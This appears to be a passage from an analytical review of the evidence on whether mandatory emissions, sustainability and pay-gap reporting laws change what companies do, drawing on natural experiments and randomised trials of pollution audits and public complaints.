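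In the UK, companies had measured and published many of their emissions before the rule began. The US Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program is more informative about the effect of measurement itself, because most of the facilities it covered had never disclosed their emissions. They had to start measuring in January 2010, and their first reports to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) were due in September 2011. The agency published the data on 11 January 2012, so for about two years managers collected figures that the public couldn't see.

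Tomar (2023), in *Greenhouse Gas Disclosure and Emissions Benchmarking*, compared American facilities with Canadian ones in the same industries, which had been disclosing their emissions since 2004. In the two years after the American facilities' data were published, their emissions fell by 7.9% relative to those of the Canadian facilities.

Tomar adjusted for regional gas prices, each region's industry output and local incentives for energy efficiency, any of which might have lowered emissions anyway. The companies increased their capital spending, which suggests that they bought cleaner equipment. They didn't cut emissions simply by producing less or moving production abroad.

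A weakness of the study is that its American figures come from the mandated reports, which facilities certify themselves and no outside party has to verify. The EPA prescribes measurement methods, runs electronic checks and can fine facilities up to $37,500 a day, but by the time of the study it had never taken enforcement action under the program. Some of the 7.9% could therefore come from changes in how facilities report, although the higher capital spending makes it unlikely that all of it does.

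To test whether measurement alone changed emissions, Tomar statistically estimated emissions for 2008 and 2009, when most facilities weren't measuring them. Emissions did not change significantly when facilities began measuring them and reporting them confidentially to the EPA, and fell only after the data were published.

This counts against the idea that managers mainly need to see their own numbers. It isn't decisive, because the comparison is between estimated and measured emissions, and error could hide a modest fall. Replacing a boiler also takes time, so managers may have planned some of the later cuts while the figures were still confidential. Even so, the result is discouraging for laws under which only the authorities see the reports, such as frontier developers' reports of critical safety incidents.

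### Learning from competitors

Pressure from outsiders doesn't seem to explain the American result. In *Can a Greenhouse Gas Disclosure Rule Lead to Emissions Reductions?*, a summary of the research on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, Tomar says there was no strong evidence of pressure from capital markets, customers or the general public. The data were listed by facility on a government website and revealed little about a company's worldwide emissions. Tomar thinks facilities used the data to compare themselves with their peers.

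After facilities' emissions figures were published, the spread of emissions between facilities in the same industry narrowed by 20–31%. Facilities whose published figures showed higher emissions per unit of production than their peers later made larger cuts. That pattern alone could just reflect facilities returning to normal after an unusually bad year. If so, more recent data that existed at the time but had not yet been published should have predicted the cuts at least as well. Tomar found that they did not. This test is probably the best single piece of evidence that companies respond to their peers' published figures.

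Facilities made larger cuts if their owners regularly looked up competitors' financial filings. Cuts were also largest at facilities whose industrial processes had initially differed most from their peers', which gave them more to learn. Over time, facilities' processes became more alike, moving towards those of low-carbon peers and away from those of high-carbon ones.

Managers still need a reason to act on what they learn. The effect was larger at facilities in states whose senators favoured action on climate change, which suggests companies were worried about future legislation. It was also larger where a company was linked by campaign contributions to its local member of the House of Representatives, perhaps because such companies were more anxious about legislation or wanted to make their representatives look good.

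After the UK required companies to publish their emissions, Grewal found that changes in a company's rank predicted whether it would cut its emissions. The link was stronger where a company saw high emissions as a risk to its reputation. For example, a company might have the third-lowest emissions among ten that disclose voluntarily. If the law then makes thirty more companies publish, and 22 of them have lower emissions, the first company falls to 25th out of 40 without changing anything. Companies in carbon-heavy industries also made larger cuts, especially if they saw a risk of regulation.

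The two studies suggest that detailed figures and company totals have different uses. Data on individual boilers and furnaces can show an engineer where a competitor does better. A company total helps little with that, but it lets journalists and investors rank companies. Tomar therefore doubts that the company-level climate rule the SEC proposed in 2022 would have led to the same kind of learning, though it might have worked through investors, as the mine safety rule did.

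The effects are oddly similar in size. The American program published largely new information, while the British rule mostly repackaged what was already available, yet the two best estimates are 7.9% and about 8%. Attention may matter about as much as information, or the match may be a coincidence between two rather imprecise numbers.

### Power plants and the reporting threshold

The American program covers facilities, not companies, and the usual threshold is 25,000 tonnes of greenhouse gas a year. A plant that emitted more than that in 2010 had to report, and could stop only after five consecutive years below 25,000 tonnes or three below 15,000. If its emissions rose back to 25,000 tonnes, it had to resume reporting. A company could therefore own a large plant whose emissions were public and a small one nearby that did not appear in the data.

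Small plants can be studied in the electricity industry because the government had collected emissions data for power plants of all sizes for years. Most industries have no such data. The data were public but awkward to find and use. *The Real Effects of Mandatory CSR Disclosure on Emissions* (Yang, Muller and Liang, 2021) uses them to follow the emission rate of coal, oil and gas plants, measured as carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour of electricity, from 2004 to 2018.

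The rate fell by 7% at plants under the program, relative to plants outside it. But where a company owned both kinds of plants, the rate at its uncovered plants rose by between 25% and 56%. In a later journal version of the study, Yang, Muller and Liang report that the reduction no longer holds for companies as a whole. They conclude that owners moved emissions from plants that had to disclose them to plants that did not.

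In a hypothetical example of such a shift, a company has a large plant and a small plant, each with an efficient generator that emits 0.4 tonnes per megawatt-hour and an old one that emits 0.9. After the program starts, the company generates 8,000 fewer megawatt-hours with the old generator at the large plant and 8,000 more with the old generator at the small plant.

| | Output (MWh) | Emissions (tonnes) | Emission rate |
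|---|---|---|---|
| Large plant, before | 100,000 | 50,000 | 0.50 |
| Large plant, after | 92,000 | 42,800 | 0.47 |
| Small plant, before | 12,000 | 5,800 | 0.48 |
| Small plant, after | 20,000 | 13,000 | 0.65 |
| Whole company, before and after | 112,000 | 55,800 | 0.50 |

The rate at the large plant falls by 7%, and the public sees its emissions drop by 7,200 tonnes. The rate at the small plant rises by 34%, but its emissions are still much less than 25,000 tonnes, so it does not have to report them. The company produces the same total electricity and carbon dioxide as before. The percentage rise is larger than the fall only because the small plant emitted much less to begin with.

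This is the clearest evidence so far that leakage can cancel a real effect. The plants under the program did change how they operated, and a study of those plants alone would have made the program look successful. NBER's summary *Emissions Disclosure Requirements Lower CO₂ Output* (2021) mentions the rise at small plants, but its title suggests a general fall in emissions.

Something other than the reporting law may explain at least part of the result. Large and small power plants do different jobs. Many small ones run only when demand peaks, and frequent starts and stops waste fuel. If cheap gas or the growth of wind power changed how often companies used small plants after 2010, those plants' emission rates might have risen without any reporting law. The study's statistical model accounts for differences between counties and between years, but not for every change that affects small plants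 alone. The disappearance of the company-level fall also doesn't prove that the fall was exactly zero.

If the result is right, it supports measuring more widely, as Mahieux and colleagues recommend for supply chains, rather than measuring less. The government already had data on the small plants, so requiring each owner to publish a total for all its power plants would have cost very little, and it would have removed the benefit of shifting output between them.

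The fall was larger, at 10%, at covered plants with publicly traded owners, which Yang and colleagues take as a sign of shareholder pressure. Tomar found no strong evidence of such pressure, but studied other industries and only the years up to 2013. Investors paid much more attention to climate change later in the decade.

Bauckloh, Klein and colleagues studied the same program at the company level. They found that affected companies reduced their carbon intensity, but not their absolute emissions, more than unaffected ones did. That could happen if companies offset cuts at reporting facilities with increases elsewhere, or if they became more efficient but also grew. Neither would benefit the atmosphere, so it matters whether a mandate requires a ratio, a total or both.

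Researchers can avoid some of these problems by measuring the environment instead of the company. Pietro Bonetti, Christian Leuz and Giovanna Michelon did this in *Internalizing Externalities through Public Pressure* (2023), a study of fracking, in which companies pump fluid into rock to release oil and gas. Several US states began to require operators to disclose the chemicals in the fluid. The researchers measured the concentration of salts typical of fracking wastewater in rivers and streams, and found that water quality improved after the disclosure rules took effect. Most of the improvement came from cleaner operation rather than less drilling. Operators also used fewer toxic chemicals and had fewer spills.

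This study is less vulnerable than the others to reporting effects and to leakage within the same river basin, because a company can't improve a river's chemistry by changing its definitions, and a spill from an unreported well shows up in the water as readily as one from a reported well. The method works only for harms that leave a recognisable trace near their source. Carbon dioxide mixes into the whole atmosphere, so nobody can trace it to its source this way.

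### Long-run effects, harder harms and missing studies

Most of this evidence covers only a few years after a law took effect, and Tomar's estimate covers only two. A company may make its cheapest improvements first and then stop, or the public may lose interest. Longer studies could show whether either happens, but comparison groups become less reliable over time. For instance, the European companies in the comparison group for the UK rule later came under the EU's own directive on non-financial reporting, which may hide part of the UK rule's effect.

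The American program may not last long enough for anyone to find out. In September 2025 the EPA proposed permanently ending reporting for 46 categories of emission source, according to its *Extending the Reporting Deadline Under the Greenhouse Gas Reporting Rule for 2025* (2026). The proposal would suspend the rest of the reporting until 2034. The agency has not made a final decision, but it has twice postponed the deadline for 2025 data, first from March to October 2026 and then to 10 March 2027 (EPA, 2026). Repeal would itself be a natural experiment, since emissions should gradually rise again if publication had kept them down, but it would also remove most of the data researchers would need to detect the rise.

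Many oil and gas companies have asked the agency to keep the program. Santarsiero (2026), in *Inside the Struggle to Dismantle America’s Greenhouse Gas Data*, found from documents released under the Freedom of Information Act that these companies have also spent more than a year trying to weaken the program's methane rules. A revision made under President Biden changed how companies must calculate methane emissions. In 2025 an industry consultant predicted that some companies' reported emissions would rise to between four and ten times their former level, though another consultant more recently expected a rise of only about 16%. At a private trade group meeting in 2023, an energy analyst called the revision a "major PR headache" and wondered how companies would explain it to investors.

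That worry suggests that oil and gas companies expect the figures to have consequences. But it has led them to lobby over how to count methane, which costs much less than finding and repairing leaks. The case also shows a limit to what we can learn from these studies. A power station can calculate its carbon dioxide quite accurately from the fuel it burns. But methane escapes through leaks that a company may not know about, so the total it publishes depends heavily on how hard it looks for them and what it assumes about the rest. The gas producer EQT reported higher methane emissions for 2025 and gave the revised rule as one of the reasons.

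This section includes no comparable study of harms that are even harder to count. Downar and colleagues note that greenhouse gases are relatively unusual among the subjects of ESG reporting because they have physical units and an agreed way to add them up. Labour practices have no accepted measure, so it is hard to check whether a company has improved. Even in mining, injuries are much easier to count than lung disease, which may appear decades later. A company has to find AI incidents before it can count them, as it does with methane leaks.

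Published estimates may also be too large because studies that find no effect are harder to publish. Suppose a reporting law truly reduces harm by 4% and a typical study has a standard error of 4 percentage points. Only about one study in six would find a statistically significant fall. If journals published only those studies, the average published fall would be about 10%, two and a half times the true effect. A published estimate of 8% from such a literature could therefore reflect a rather smaller true effect.

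There is no direct estimate of how strong this filter is for disclosure laws, but it doesn't block every null result. The power-plant study was published even though it found that the fall disappears at company level, and Bauckloh and colleagues report no improvement in absolute emissions. Both results are for whole companies, while most of the clearest reductions are at individual mines and plants.

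## Natural experiments with broad sustainability reports

The mine safety and carbon rules require every company to report the same few figures. A broad sustainability report covers pollution, working conditions, human rights and bribery together, and the company often chooses what to measure. To test whether a law requiring such reports changed conduct, researchers need an outcome measure about as broad as the report. Many have used commercial ESG ratings, and much of the disagreement about these laws comes from that choice.

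### China's 2008 mandate

In 2008 China began to require companies in two stock market indexes, one in Shanghai and one in Shenzhen, to report on their social responsibility, but didn't require them to spend anything on it. *The effect of mandatory CSR disclosure on firm profitability and social externalities* (Chen, Hung and Wang, 2018) used difference-in-differences to compare these companies with others that didn't have to report, and found that the reporting companies became less profitable. Their sales fell, while their operating costs and asset write-downs rose, according to HKUST's summary of the research, *CSR when companies pay and society benefits* (2019). Chen and colleagues infer that companies closed some plants and spent more on pollution control and staff.

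In the cities with the highest proportion of companies under the rule, industrial wastewater fell by 28% and sulphur dioxide by 24% between 2006 and 2011, more than in other cities. As with the river measurements in the fracking study, a company can't improve these figures by rewriting its report.

The falls are suspiciously large, and their direction is more believable than their size. They are for whole cities, including factories that the rule didn't cover. If the covered companies produced half of a city's wastewater, they would have had to cut theirs by 56% to bring the city's total down by 28% on their own. Either other factories also cut their pollution or something else contributed to the falls. China's five-year plan for 2006–2010 set a national target for cutting sulphur dioxide, and if officials pushed hardest in cities with many large listed companies, some of the fall attributed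 to the reporting rule would be due to their work instead.

Chen and colleagues conclude that the public gained at the expense of shareholders. That is true on average, but state-owned companies accounted for most of the fall in profits, while other companies accounted for most of the fall in pollution. Companies with more government control spent especially heavily on staff protection and public relations. Companies outside state ownership had no comparable fall in profits, so their pollution cuts may have been fairly cheap, as emissions cuts seem to have been under the UK's carbon rule.

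It is unclear how far these findings apply to other countries. *Does Disclosure Mandate Affect Firms Contribution to Poverty Alleviation* notes that in an economy led so heavily by government, political factors often shape companies' responses to a mandate more than economic ones do. A Chinese company may treat a reporting rule as a sign of what officials want and act accordingly, regardless of who reads the report.

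A later Chinese rule, which made some companies report their contributions to poverty alleviation on top of their general ESG reporting, had a worse side effect. *The Externalities of Mandatory ESG Disclosure*, by Jiang, Kang and colleagues, found that these companies spent significantly more on fighting poverty but also polluted more. The rise in pollution was concentrated in companies that were short of money or faced fierce competition. The prominence of the new number apparently drew money away from other ESG issues. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model predicts a similar shift from unmeasured tasks to measured ones, but these companies were already reporting on ESG issues in general.

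### The dispute over the EU's directive

The EU's Directive 2014/95 required listed companies, banks and insurers with more than 500 employees to report on the environment, their staff, human rights and bribery from the 2017 financial year. The directive didn't specify any indicators. Companies could choose their own reporting framework, and could leave out a topic if they explained why. Each member state decided whether to require assurance and how to punish non-compliance. The maximum fine was €150,000 in Italy and about €1,500 in Bulgaria.

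*Real Effects of a Widespread CSR Reporting Mandate* (Fiechter, Hitz and Lehmann, 2022) found that companies under the EU's non-financial reporting directive increased their sustainability activities, starting before it took effect. The increase was concentrated in companies that had previously done and reported little. *The effects of the EU non-financial reporting directive on corporate social responsibility* (Cuomo, Gaia and colleagues, 2022) also found that both transparency and performance rose.

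An early start makes sense, because a company that knows in 2015 that it will have to describe its environmental policies in 2018 has a reason to adopt some. But *Does mandating corporate social and environmental disclosure improve social and environmental performance?* (de Villiers, Dumay and colleagues, 2025) didn't find that the directive improved performance. It compared the ratings of 343 EU companies with those of 470 American ones, before the directive (2009–2013) and after it took effect (2018–2020). The EU companies' environmental scores rose by about six points less than the American companies' scores, and the difference in social scores wasn't statistically significant.

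De Villiers and colleagues give two reasons for the conflict. Fiechter and colleagues had data for only one reporting year under the directive, and almost a third of their EU sample consisted of UK companies, which became subject to several new British social laws in the same period. When de Villiers and colleagues add UK companies to their own sample, the improvement in social scores becomes significant, though only at the lenient 10% level. They conclude that British law was responsible. That is plausible, but the directive also applied to UK companies, so this result doesn't separate its effect from that of British law.

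The early start doesn't explain the disagreement unless the improvement faded. De Villiers and colleagues leave out 2014–2017, but if companies improved in those years and stayed better, the gain would still show up in 2018–2020.

Their result on social performance also depends on whether gains are measured in points or percentages. Between 2013 and 2020 the average social score rose from 58.1 to 74.4 in the EU and from 44.7 to 58.9 in the US. The EU companies gained more in points (16.3 against 14.2) but less in percentage terms (28% against 32%). The US companies' environmental scores rose more on both measures, but they started at 32, which left them more room to rise than the EU companies, which started at 58.

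### Why ratings are a poor measure of conduct

Both sides of this dispute rely on a database now called Refinitiv, which combines more than 750 data points per company into scores. Suppose a simpler rating agency asks ten yes-or-no questions, such as whether the company has a water policy, and counts a missing answer as a no. A company could answer yes to six of them but publishes only three of those answers, so it scores 30 out of 100. A new law makes it publish everything, and its score rises to 60, even though its factories pollute as much as before. A researcher who treated the score as a measure of performance would report that the law had greatly improved the company's performance, when it had only changed what the company disclosed.

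De Villiers and colleagues argue that Refinitiv measures underlying performance because it also draws on news reports and campaign groups. That helps a bit, but the one Greek company in their own sample gives reason for doubt. Its environmental score was exactly zero from 2011 to 2015, then rose to 14 in 2017 and 26 in 2019. The company may have done nothing for the environment for five years, but it seems more likely that it published no environmental information.

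Refinitiv also scores companies partly against others in their industry, and it kept adding companies to its database over these years. A company's score can therefore rise because Refinitiv added weaker ones.

This bias should have made the directive look more effective. If the law led European companies to publish more, their ratings should have risen even if their conduct stayed the same, so Fiechter and colleagues could have found an effect that came partly from the extra disclosure. To guard against this, they also looked at new initiatives and at companies' systems for managing sustainability, and found increases there too. Those are better evidence than ratings, though a new initiative may not reduce any harm.

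The null result has a different problem. American companies' average environmental score nearly doubled between 2009 and 2020, probably in part because they voluntarily disclosed more. If so, de Villiers and colleagues were comparing two trends in disclosure. They also found no effect using ratings from MSCI, another large provider, which makes it less likely that a quirk of Refinitiv's method explains the result but doesn't settle whether European companies did less harm.

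### Tonnes instead of scores

In *Corporate environmental performance under the NFRD*, Ernst tested the directive's effect on physical quantities: greenhouse gas emissions, water use and waste. (Directive 2014/95 is usually called the Non-Financial Reporting Directive, or NFRD.) Ernst compared EU companies with companies that operate only in the US, from 2010 to 2021, and reported that the directive cut total emissions by 14–22%, depending on the statistical method. The 14% seems to be a slip, because it matches the estimate for direct emissions only. The corresponding estimate for total emissions works out at about 17%. The main method also showed a fall in waste, but the evidence on water use was weaker.

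The average combines very different results across industries. Total emissions fell significantly at financial and health care companies but not at energy, materials or utility companies, which emit far more.

| Industry | Average emissions per company (million tonnes a year) | Estimated change in total emissions | Statistically significant at 5%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financials | 0.36 | −22% | Yes |
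| Health care | 0.77 | −25% | Yes |
| Utilities | 8.0 | −14% | No |
| Energy | 13.6 | −8% | No |
| Materials | 13.9 | −11% | No |

A 22% cut at the average financial company saves about 78,000 tonnes a year, less than 1% of what the average energy company emits. The strongest evidence of improvement comes from the companies that emit the least. The estimates for high-emitting industries are also negative, and some might have reached significance with more companies, so the directive may have had an effect there too.

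Even this evidence is weaker than it looks, because most of the cut at financial companies was in emissions from their suppliers, which companies usually estimate instead of measuring. The data provider also uses its own model to fill gaps when a company publishes nothing. If the model puts a bank's emissions at 100 units and the bank's first published figure is 85, the data show a 15% cut even if its emissions didn't change. Ernst adjusts for the average difference between modelled and published figures, but companies with flattering figures may be the quickest to publish them.

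The American comparison group is also a problem. As a check, Ernst ran the same analysis on Japanese and Swiss companies as if the directive had applied to them, and found a significant fall in their emissions too. Ernst discounts this result because those companies were already on a different path from the EU companies before 2016, and concludes that an international trend can't explain the European result. I don't think that follows, because a failed check can't rule out such a trend. American companies may simply have been slow to cut emissions in these years.

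Another of Ernst's results points the other way. American companies with a subsidiary in the EU cut their emissions by about 19% relative to purely domestic ones. If the directive caused that, it also partly affected the American companies that de Villiers and colleagues used for comparison, so their method would understate its effect. But the companies with EU subsidiaries are much larger and may have been under more pressure from investors anyway.

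Based on the four studies, the directive probably led some companies to adopt new policies and may have lowered emissions outside heavy industry. Each study's evidence is much weaker than the evidence on mines or on plants in the EU's carbon market, where someone other than the company inspected or verified the outcome.

### Pay gaps and modern slavery statements

Since 2017, the law in Great Britain has required employers with at least 250 staff to publish the gap between men's and women's average hourly pay. *Pay Transparency and Gender Equality*, by Blundell, Duchini and colleagues, compares employers somewhat above that size with employers somewhat below it, using a government pay survey instead of the published gaps. It finds that the law closed nearly a fifth of the pay gap, mainly because men's pay grew more slowly.

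Suppose a company pays men £20 an hour and women £17, a gap of 15%. It had planned to raise everyone's pay by 5%. Because it now has to publish the gap, it gives women the 5% and men only 2%.

| | Men | Women | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | £20.00 | £17.00 | 15% |
| Planned rise | £21.00 | £17.85 | 15% |
| Rise under the law | £20.40 | £17.85 | 12.5% |

This is a real effect, since people's pay changed. But the women earn what they would have earned anyway, and the company saves 60p an hour on each man. Harm fell if the harm was unequal pay, but not if it was women's low pay. A metric that reports the gap between two groups improves whether the lower-paid group's pay rises or the higher-paid group's pay falls, and a company will tend to choose whichever costs it less. It could also narrow the gap by moving its cleaners to a contractor, if most of them are women, which would be leakage.

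The Modern Slavery Act 2015 requires companies with a turnover of at least £36 million to publish a yearly statement on what they have done to keep slavery and trafficking out of their business and supply chains. A company may comply by stating that it has taken no steps. De Villiers and colleagues cite the act as one of the British laws that could explain why UK companies have better social scores. Those scores depend partly on what companies disclose, so the act could raise them even if it didn't reduce slavery.

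Forced labour is hard to find, and no survey like the government's pay survey shows how much of it a company's suppliers used before and after the act. The closest evidence is on the similar Californian law, where compliance was high but mostly symbolic. The statements may have done some good that nobody has been able to measure, but there is much less evidence that they reduce harm than there is for the pay gap figures.

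### More misconduct or more detection

A reporting law that leads companies to write more about their good deeds may also lead them to exaggerate. In the working paper *Transparency and the Visibility of Misconduct* (European Corporate Governance Institute, 2026), Akyildirim, Gozgor and colleagues studied 7,939 companies in 53 countries from 2007 to 2021. Of those countries, 27 introduced ESG reporting mandates. The researchers used records from the data firm RepRisk to count cases in which the media or campaign groups accused a company of misleading communication. In one case, Ryanair called itself Europe's greenest airline but appeared on a campaign group's list of the continent's ten largest emitters.

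In an average year, 3.9% of companies had at least one such case. After a mandate the probability rose by 1.1 percentage points. That could mean that companies misled people more often or that outsiders caught them more often. The increase could even conceal an improvement:

| | Companies that mislead | Share of those caught | Companies with a recorded case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the mandate | 10% | 39% | 3.9% |
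| More misconduct | 12.8% | 39% | 5% |
| More detection | 10% | 50% | 5% |
| Less misconduct, much more detection | 8% | 62.5% | 5% |

Only the last column is observable, and it is the same in all three cases after the mandate, so Akyildirim and colleagues looked at where the increase occurred. They reasoned that companies would exaggerate more where nobody was watching, and that detection would rise most where many people were. The increase was concentrated among large companies and those that financial analysts follow. It was also greater in countries with effective governments, free media and active campaign groups. Government mandates led to a clear increase, but stock exchange mandates did not.

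In countries that required environmental, social and governance reporting one topic at a time, recorded cases also rose on topics that companies didn't yet have to report on. Wider scrutiny explains this better than exaggeration in the new reports does. Once a mandate was in force, share prices also fell further after an accusation, especially one that was serious, new and widely reported.

This is fairly persuasive evidence that detection improved, but weaker evidence about conduct. Large companies may also have published many more claims once they had to report, which would give journalists more misleading claims to catch even if companies were as honest as before. Akyildirim and colleagues partly address this by looking only at companies that already published sustainability reports before the mandate, and they still find an increase. They treat the overall result as a rejection of the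 idea that mandates deter misleading claims, but it can't rule that out, because recorded cases can rise even when companies make fewer misleading claims, if a large enough share of those claims is caught (last row of the table).

The number of accusations is therefore a poor measure of whether a new reporting law is working, at least in its first years. The increase in accusations lasted about four years and then became statistically indistinguishable from zero, perhaps because companies had become more careful or watchdogs had lost interest.

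### Comparable reports and the EU's retreat

Companies under the 2014 directive could use different frameworks, which made the companies hard to compare. A change at the voluntary Carbon Disclosure Project gives some idea of the effect of a common format. In 2018 the project reorganised its questionnaire to match an international framework for climate reporting. Companies supplied much the same information, but in a form that was easier to compare. Aaron Yoon, Jeong-Bon Kim and Yi-Chun Chen followed more than 14,000 companies in 91 countries from 2015 to 2020. Yoon writes in a summary for ECGI that companies using the new format cut their direct emissions by 5.9% in the first year, and by 7.7% by the third, relative to similar companies that didn't use it.

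Supply-chain emissions fell too, by about 3.6%, so the companies don't seem to have just moved their pollution to suppliers. The cuts were largest in highly competitive global industries, which fits Tomar's finding that American facilities learned from their competitors' figures. Companies acted much the same whether or not their own figures were audited, but they cut more in industries where audits were standard. An audited figure probably isn't much use for comparison if other companies' figures are unreliable.

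The study's main weakness is that companies chose to take part. Those that adopted the new format may already have been planning to cut emissions, and matching them with companies in the same industry and country doesn't remove that difference. The study supports a common format, but it doesn't show what would happen if a law imposed one on companies that would rather not report.

The EU was about to try this with the Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive, which replaced the 2014 directive, removed the option to explain instead of reporting, and imposed common standards. It would eventually have applied to tens of thousands of companies, but in 2026 the EU exempted most of them by limiting it to companies with more than 1,000 employees and more than €450 million in annual turnover.

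Supporters of the cut said that the cost of reporting was making European companies less competitive, a concern that Mario Draghi's 2024 report on the EU economy had made prominent. The evidence is mixed. Profits fell in China, mainly at state-owned companies. Yoon reports that companies using the common climate format kept their profit margins and grew their sales faster, but they had chosen to report. ESCP Business School's *Concerns over the EU Supply Chain Act appear overstated* describes a study of a French law that requires large companies to look for and prevent abuses in their supply chains. The study found that costs rose at first and that lasting efficiency gains followed. The law requires action as well as a report, so the study is only a rough guide to what reporting costs.

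The cost argument is strongest for smaller companies, because reporting has fixed costs. But size is a crude way to decide which companies should report on harm. Under the new limits, a chemical manufacturer with 600 workers is exempt, while a large insurer has to report. Ernst suggests tailoring the requirements to each industry, including emissions targets for the heaviest polluters.

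## Randomised experiments on audits, publicity and internal feedback

Even the best natural experiment cannot rule out that the companies under a law differed from the others in some unmeasured way. Selecting companies by lottery avoids this problem, because the selected companies differ from the rest only by chance.

Legislatures almost never choose at random who must comply with a disclosure law. They would have to justify burdening one company but not its rival, and randomising by country would give too small a sample. Regulators have more freedom to vary how they administer a law, such as which auditor visits a factory. Most experiments therefore test only one of the steps between a metric and a decision.

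The Indian state of Maharashtra came closest to randomising a whole scheme. In 2017 it began publishing star ratings of large factories' air pollution and brought factories into the scheme in random order, according to EPIC India's *Information disclosure to improve environmental regulation*. The first phase covered 198 factories. The plan in AEA RCT Registry's *Clearing the Air* (2017) was to publish the ratings of 79, send 40 their ratings privately and leave 79 unrated. Comparing private ratings with no ratings would show whether managers act on their own figures, and comparing public with private ratings would show what publicity adds.

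That is the ideal test of a disclosure mandate, but J-PAL's *Increasing the Transparency of Environmental Regulation in India* dates the study to 2017–2019 and still lists the results as forthcoming. The lack of results doesn't mean the trial found no effect, though trials that find none may be harder to publish.

### Who pays the auditor

In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories with high pollution potential must have an outside auditor measure their pollution every year. The factory normally chooses and pays the auditor, who visits for about a day in each of three seasons and sends the results to the factory and the state's pollution regulator. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested whether a different arrangement would make the audits more honest.

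The low price of existing audits gave reason to doubt them. Factories reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so some auditors had presumably skipped measurements and made up the readings.

The experiment covered 473 factories over two years. A lottery put about half of them under new rules:

| | Usual rules | New rules |
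|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | The factory | A lottery |
| Who pays the auditor | The factory | A central pool, at a fixed 45,000 rupees |
| Re-checks | None that auditors knew of | Independent engineers repeat 20% of readings |
| Pay for accuracy | None | In the second year, 35,000 to 52,500 rupees, depending on accuracy |

The re-checkers arrived unannounced, typically ten days after the auditor, and measured the same pollutants at the same places. Near the end of the experiment, they also visited some factories audited under the usual rules, so the researchers could compare auditors' honesty between the two groups.

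Under the usual rules, auditors reported that 73% of factories had particulate readings just below the legal limit (75% to 100% of it), but re-checkers found only 19% in that range. Auditors reported 7% of factories over the limit, while re-checkers found 59%. Under the new rules, auditors reported 39% of factories just below the limit, still well above the 14% that re-checkers found.

Under the usual rules, 29% of readings across all pollutants falsely showed a factory within the limit. The new rules cut these false reports by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once and reported higher pollution under the new ones, so the improvement didn't come from recruiting more honest auditors.

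Factories under the new rules also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations in a separate survey about six months after the last audits. Most of the fall was in water pollution, and air pollution didn't change significantly. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly rose, because the improvement came almost entirely from the dirtiest factories.

The regulator's penalties probably explain this pattern. When its own inspectors found a reading less than one and a half times the limit, it threatened closure or cut off the factory's electricity in fewer than 10% of cases. For readings over ten times the limit, it did so in more than 70%. A very dirty factory therefore had much more to lose from an honest audit than one slightly over the limit. The model of real and cosmetic effort assumed a steady reward for each unit of reported improvement, but here a factory only had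 to avoid a very bad reading, which it could do with a false report instead of reducing its pollution.

The size of the fall in pollution is less certain than that of the fall in false reporting. Much of the estimated fall in pollution comes from a few extremely dirty factories under the usual rules, and capping the highest 1% of readings roughly halves the estimate, to 0.11 standard deviations. Duflo and colleagues think those readings are genuine because the same factories had long records of violations.

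The audit reports went to the regulator, not the public. Confidential reporting had no significant effect under the US greenhouse gas program, but the agency running it had never taken enforcement action. In Gujarat, by contrast, the electricity or water of about one factory in ten had been cut off in the year before the experiment. Confidential reports can evidently change conduct if the authority that reads them believes them and regularly punishes what they reveal. Confidential AI incident reports could therefore have more effect than the US result suggests, depending on how authorities respond to them.

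The lottery applied the new rules as a package, so the experiment can't show how much the change of payer contributed, or prove that companies shouldn't pay their own auditors. Central payment alone might do little, since an auditor could keep the fee and also take money from the factory for a good report. Reported pollution jumped by 0.26 standard deviations when auditors began to be paid for accuracy, which suggests that this part mattered. But the change began at the same time for every factory under the new rules, so this evidence isn't experimental. There is also tentative evidence that auditors became more accurate at factories under the usual rules after their work had been re-checked.

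The regulator adopted much of the package. Its January 2015 guidelines provided for random assignment, fees that auditors and factories don't negotiate, and independent re-checks, according to IGC's *Innovative regulations to reduce pollution*. The two-year trial was too short to show whether re-checkers would eventually collude with auditors.

Another Indian experiment changed the price of polluting. *The Benefits and Costs of Emissions Trading* (Greenstone, Pande and colleagues, 2022) found that factories assigned by lottery to a market in particulate emissions polluted 20–30% less than factories under ordinary regulation. That reduction is larger than most estimates for reporting rules, although the industries and pollutants differ too much for an exact comparison.

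### Public and private complaints in China

China has unusually good public data on pollution. Automatic monitors at 24,620 of its largest polluters record emissions continuously, and provincial websites publish the readings hourly. Yet in 2019 more than a third of these companies broke a legal limit at least once. Local officials could see the violations, but they were under pressure to protect growth and jobs.

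*Does the Squeaky Wheel Get More Grease?* (Buntaine, Greenstone and colleagues, 2024) tested whether complaints from citizens would make officials act on figures they already had. The researchers checked for violations daily for almost eight months in 2020. They had randomly assigned one in seven companies to receive no complaint from the experiment, five in seven to receive private complaints and one in seven public ones.

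Volunteers complained privately by sending the local environmental bureau a direct message, using the government's website or hotline, or telephoning the company. They complained publicly by posting on Weibo, a social network similar to Twitter, and tagging the bureau. The private and public complaints had essentially the same wording. The volunteers made 2,941 complaints, at most one a week about any company.

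| Complaints | Violations per 1,000 company-days | Sulphur dioxide concentration | Water pollution (chemical oxygen demand) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.4 | | |
| Private | 7.1 | No significant change | No significant change |
| Public | 3.6 | −12.2% | −3.7% |

These averages include companies that never broke a limit and so never received a complaint. Public complaints cut violations by about 62% and private ones by about 24%. The effect of private complaints on emissions is the closest to a null result in these experiments.

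The experiment measures the added effect of someone visibly objecting to a published pollution figure. It doesn't measure the effect of publishing the figures, because they were public in all three groups. The American mine safety rule also seems to have worked by drawing attention to figures that were already public.

To test whether visibility was the reason, the researchers paid a marketing company to add about ten likes and shares to half of the Weibo posts. The bureaus were about 40% more likely to reply to those posts, from a base of 15.5%, and on-site investigations rose by nearly 65%. Buntaine and colleagues conclude that officials feared public anger could turn into protests, which can end an official's career. Makers of finished goods responded no more consistently than other companies, so protecting their image with customers doesn't seem to have been the companies' motive. Telephoning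 a company privately also worked no better than complaining privately to officials.

Complying was fairly easy. On visits with inspectors, the researchers noticed that almost all large polluters already owned the equipment they needed but sometimes switched it off to save energy. Public pressure might achieve less where a company has to invent a solution first.

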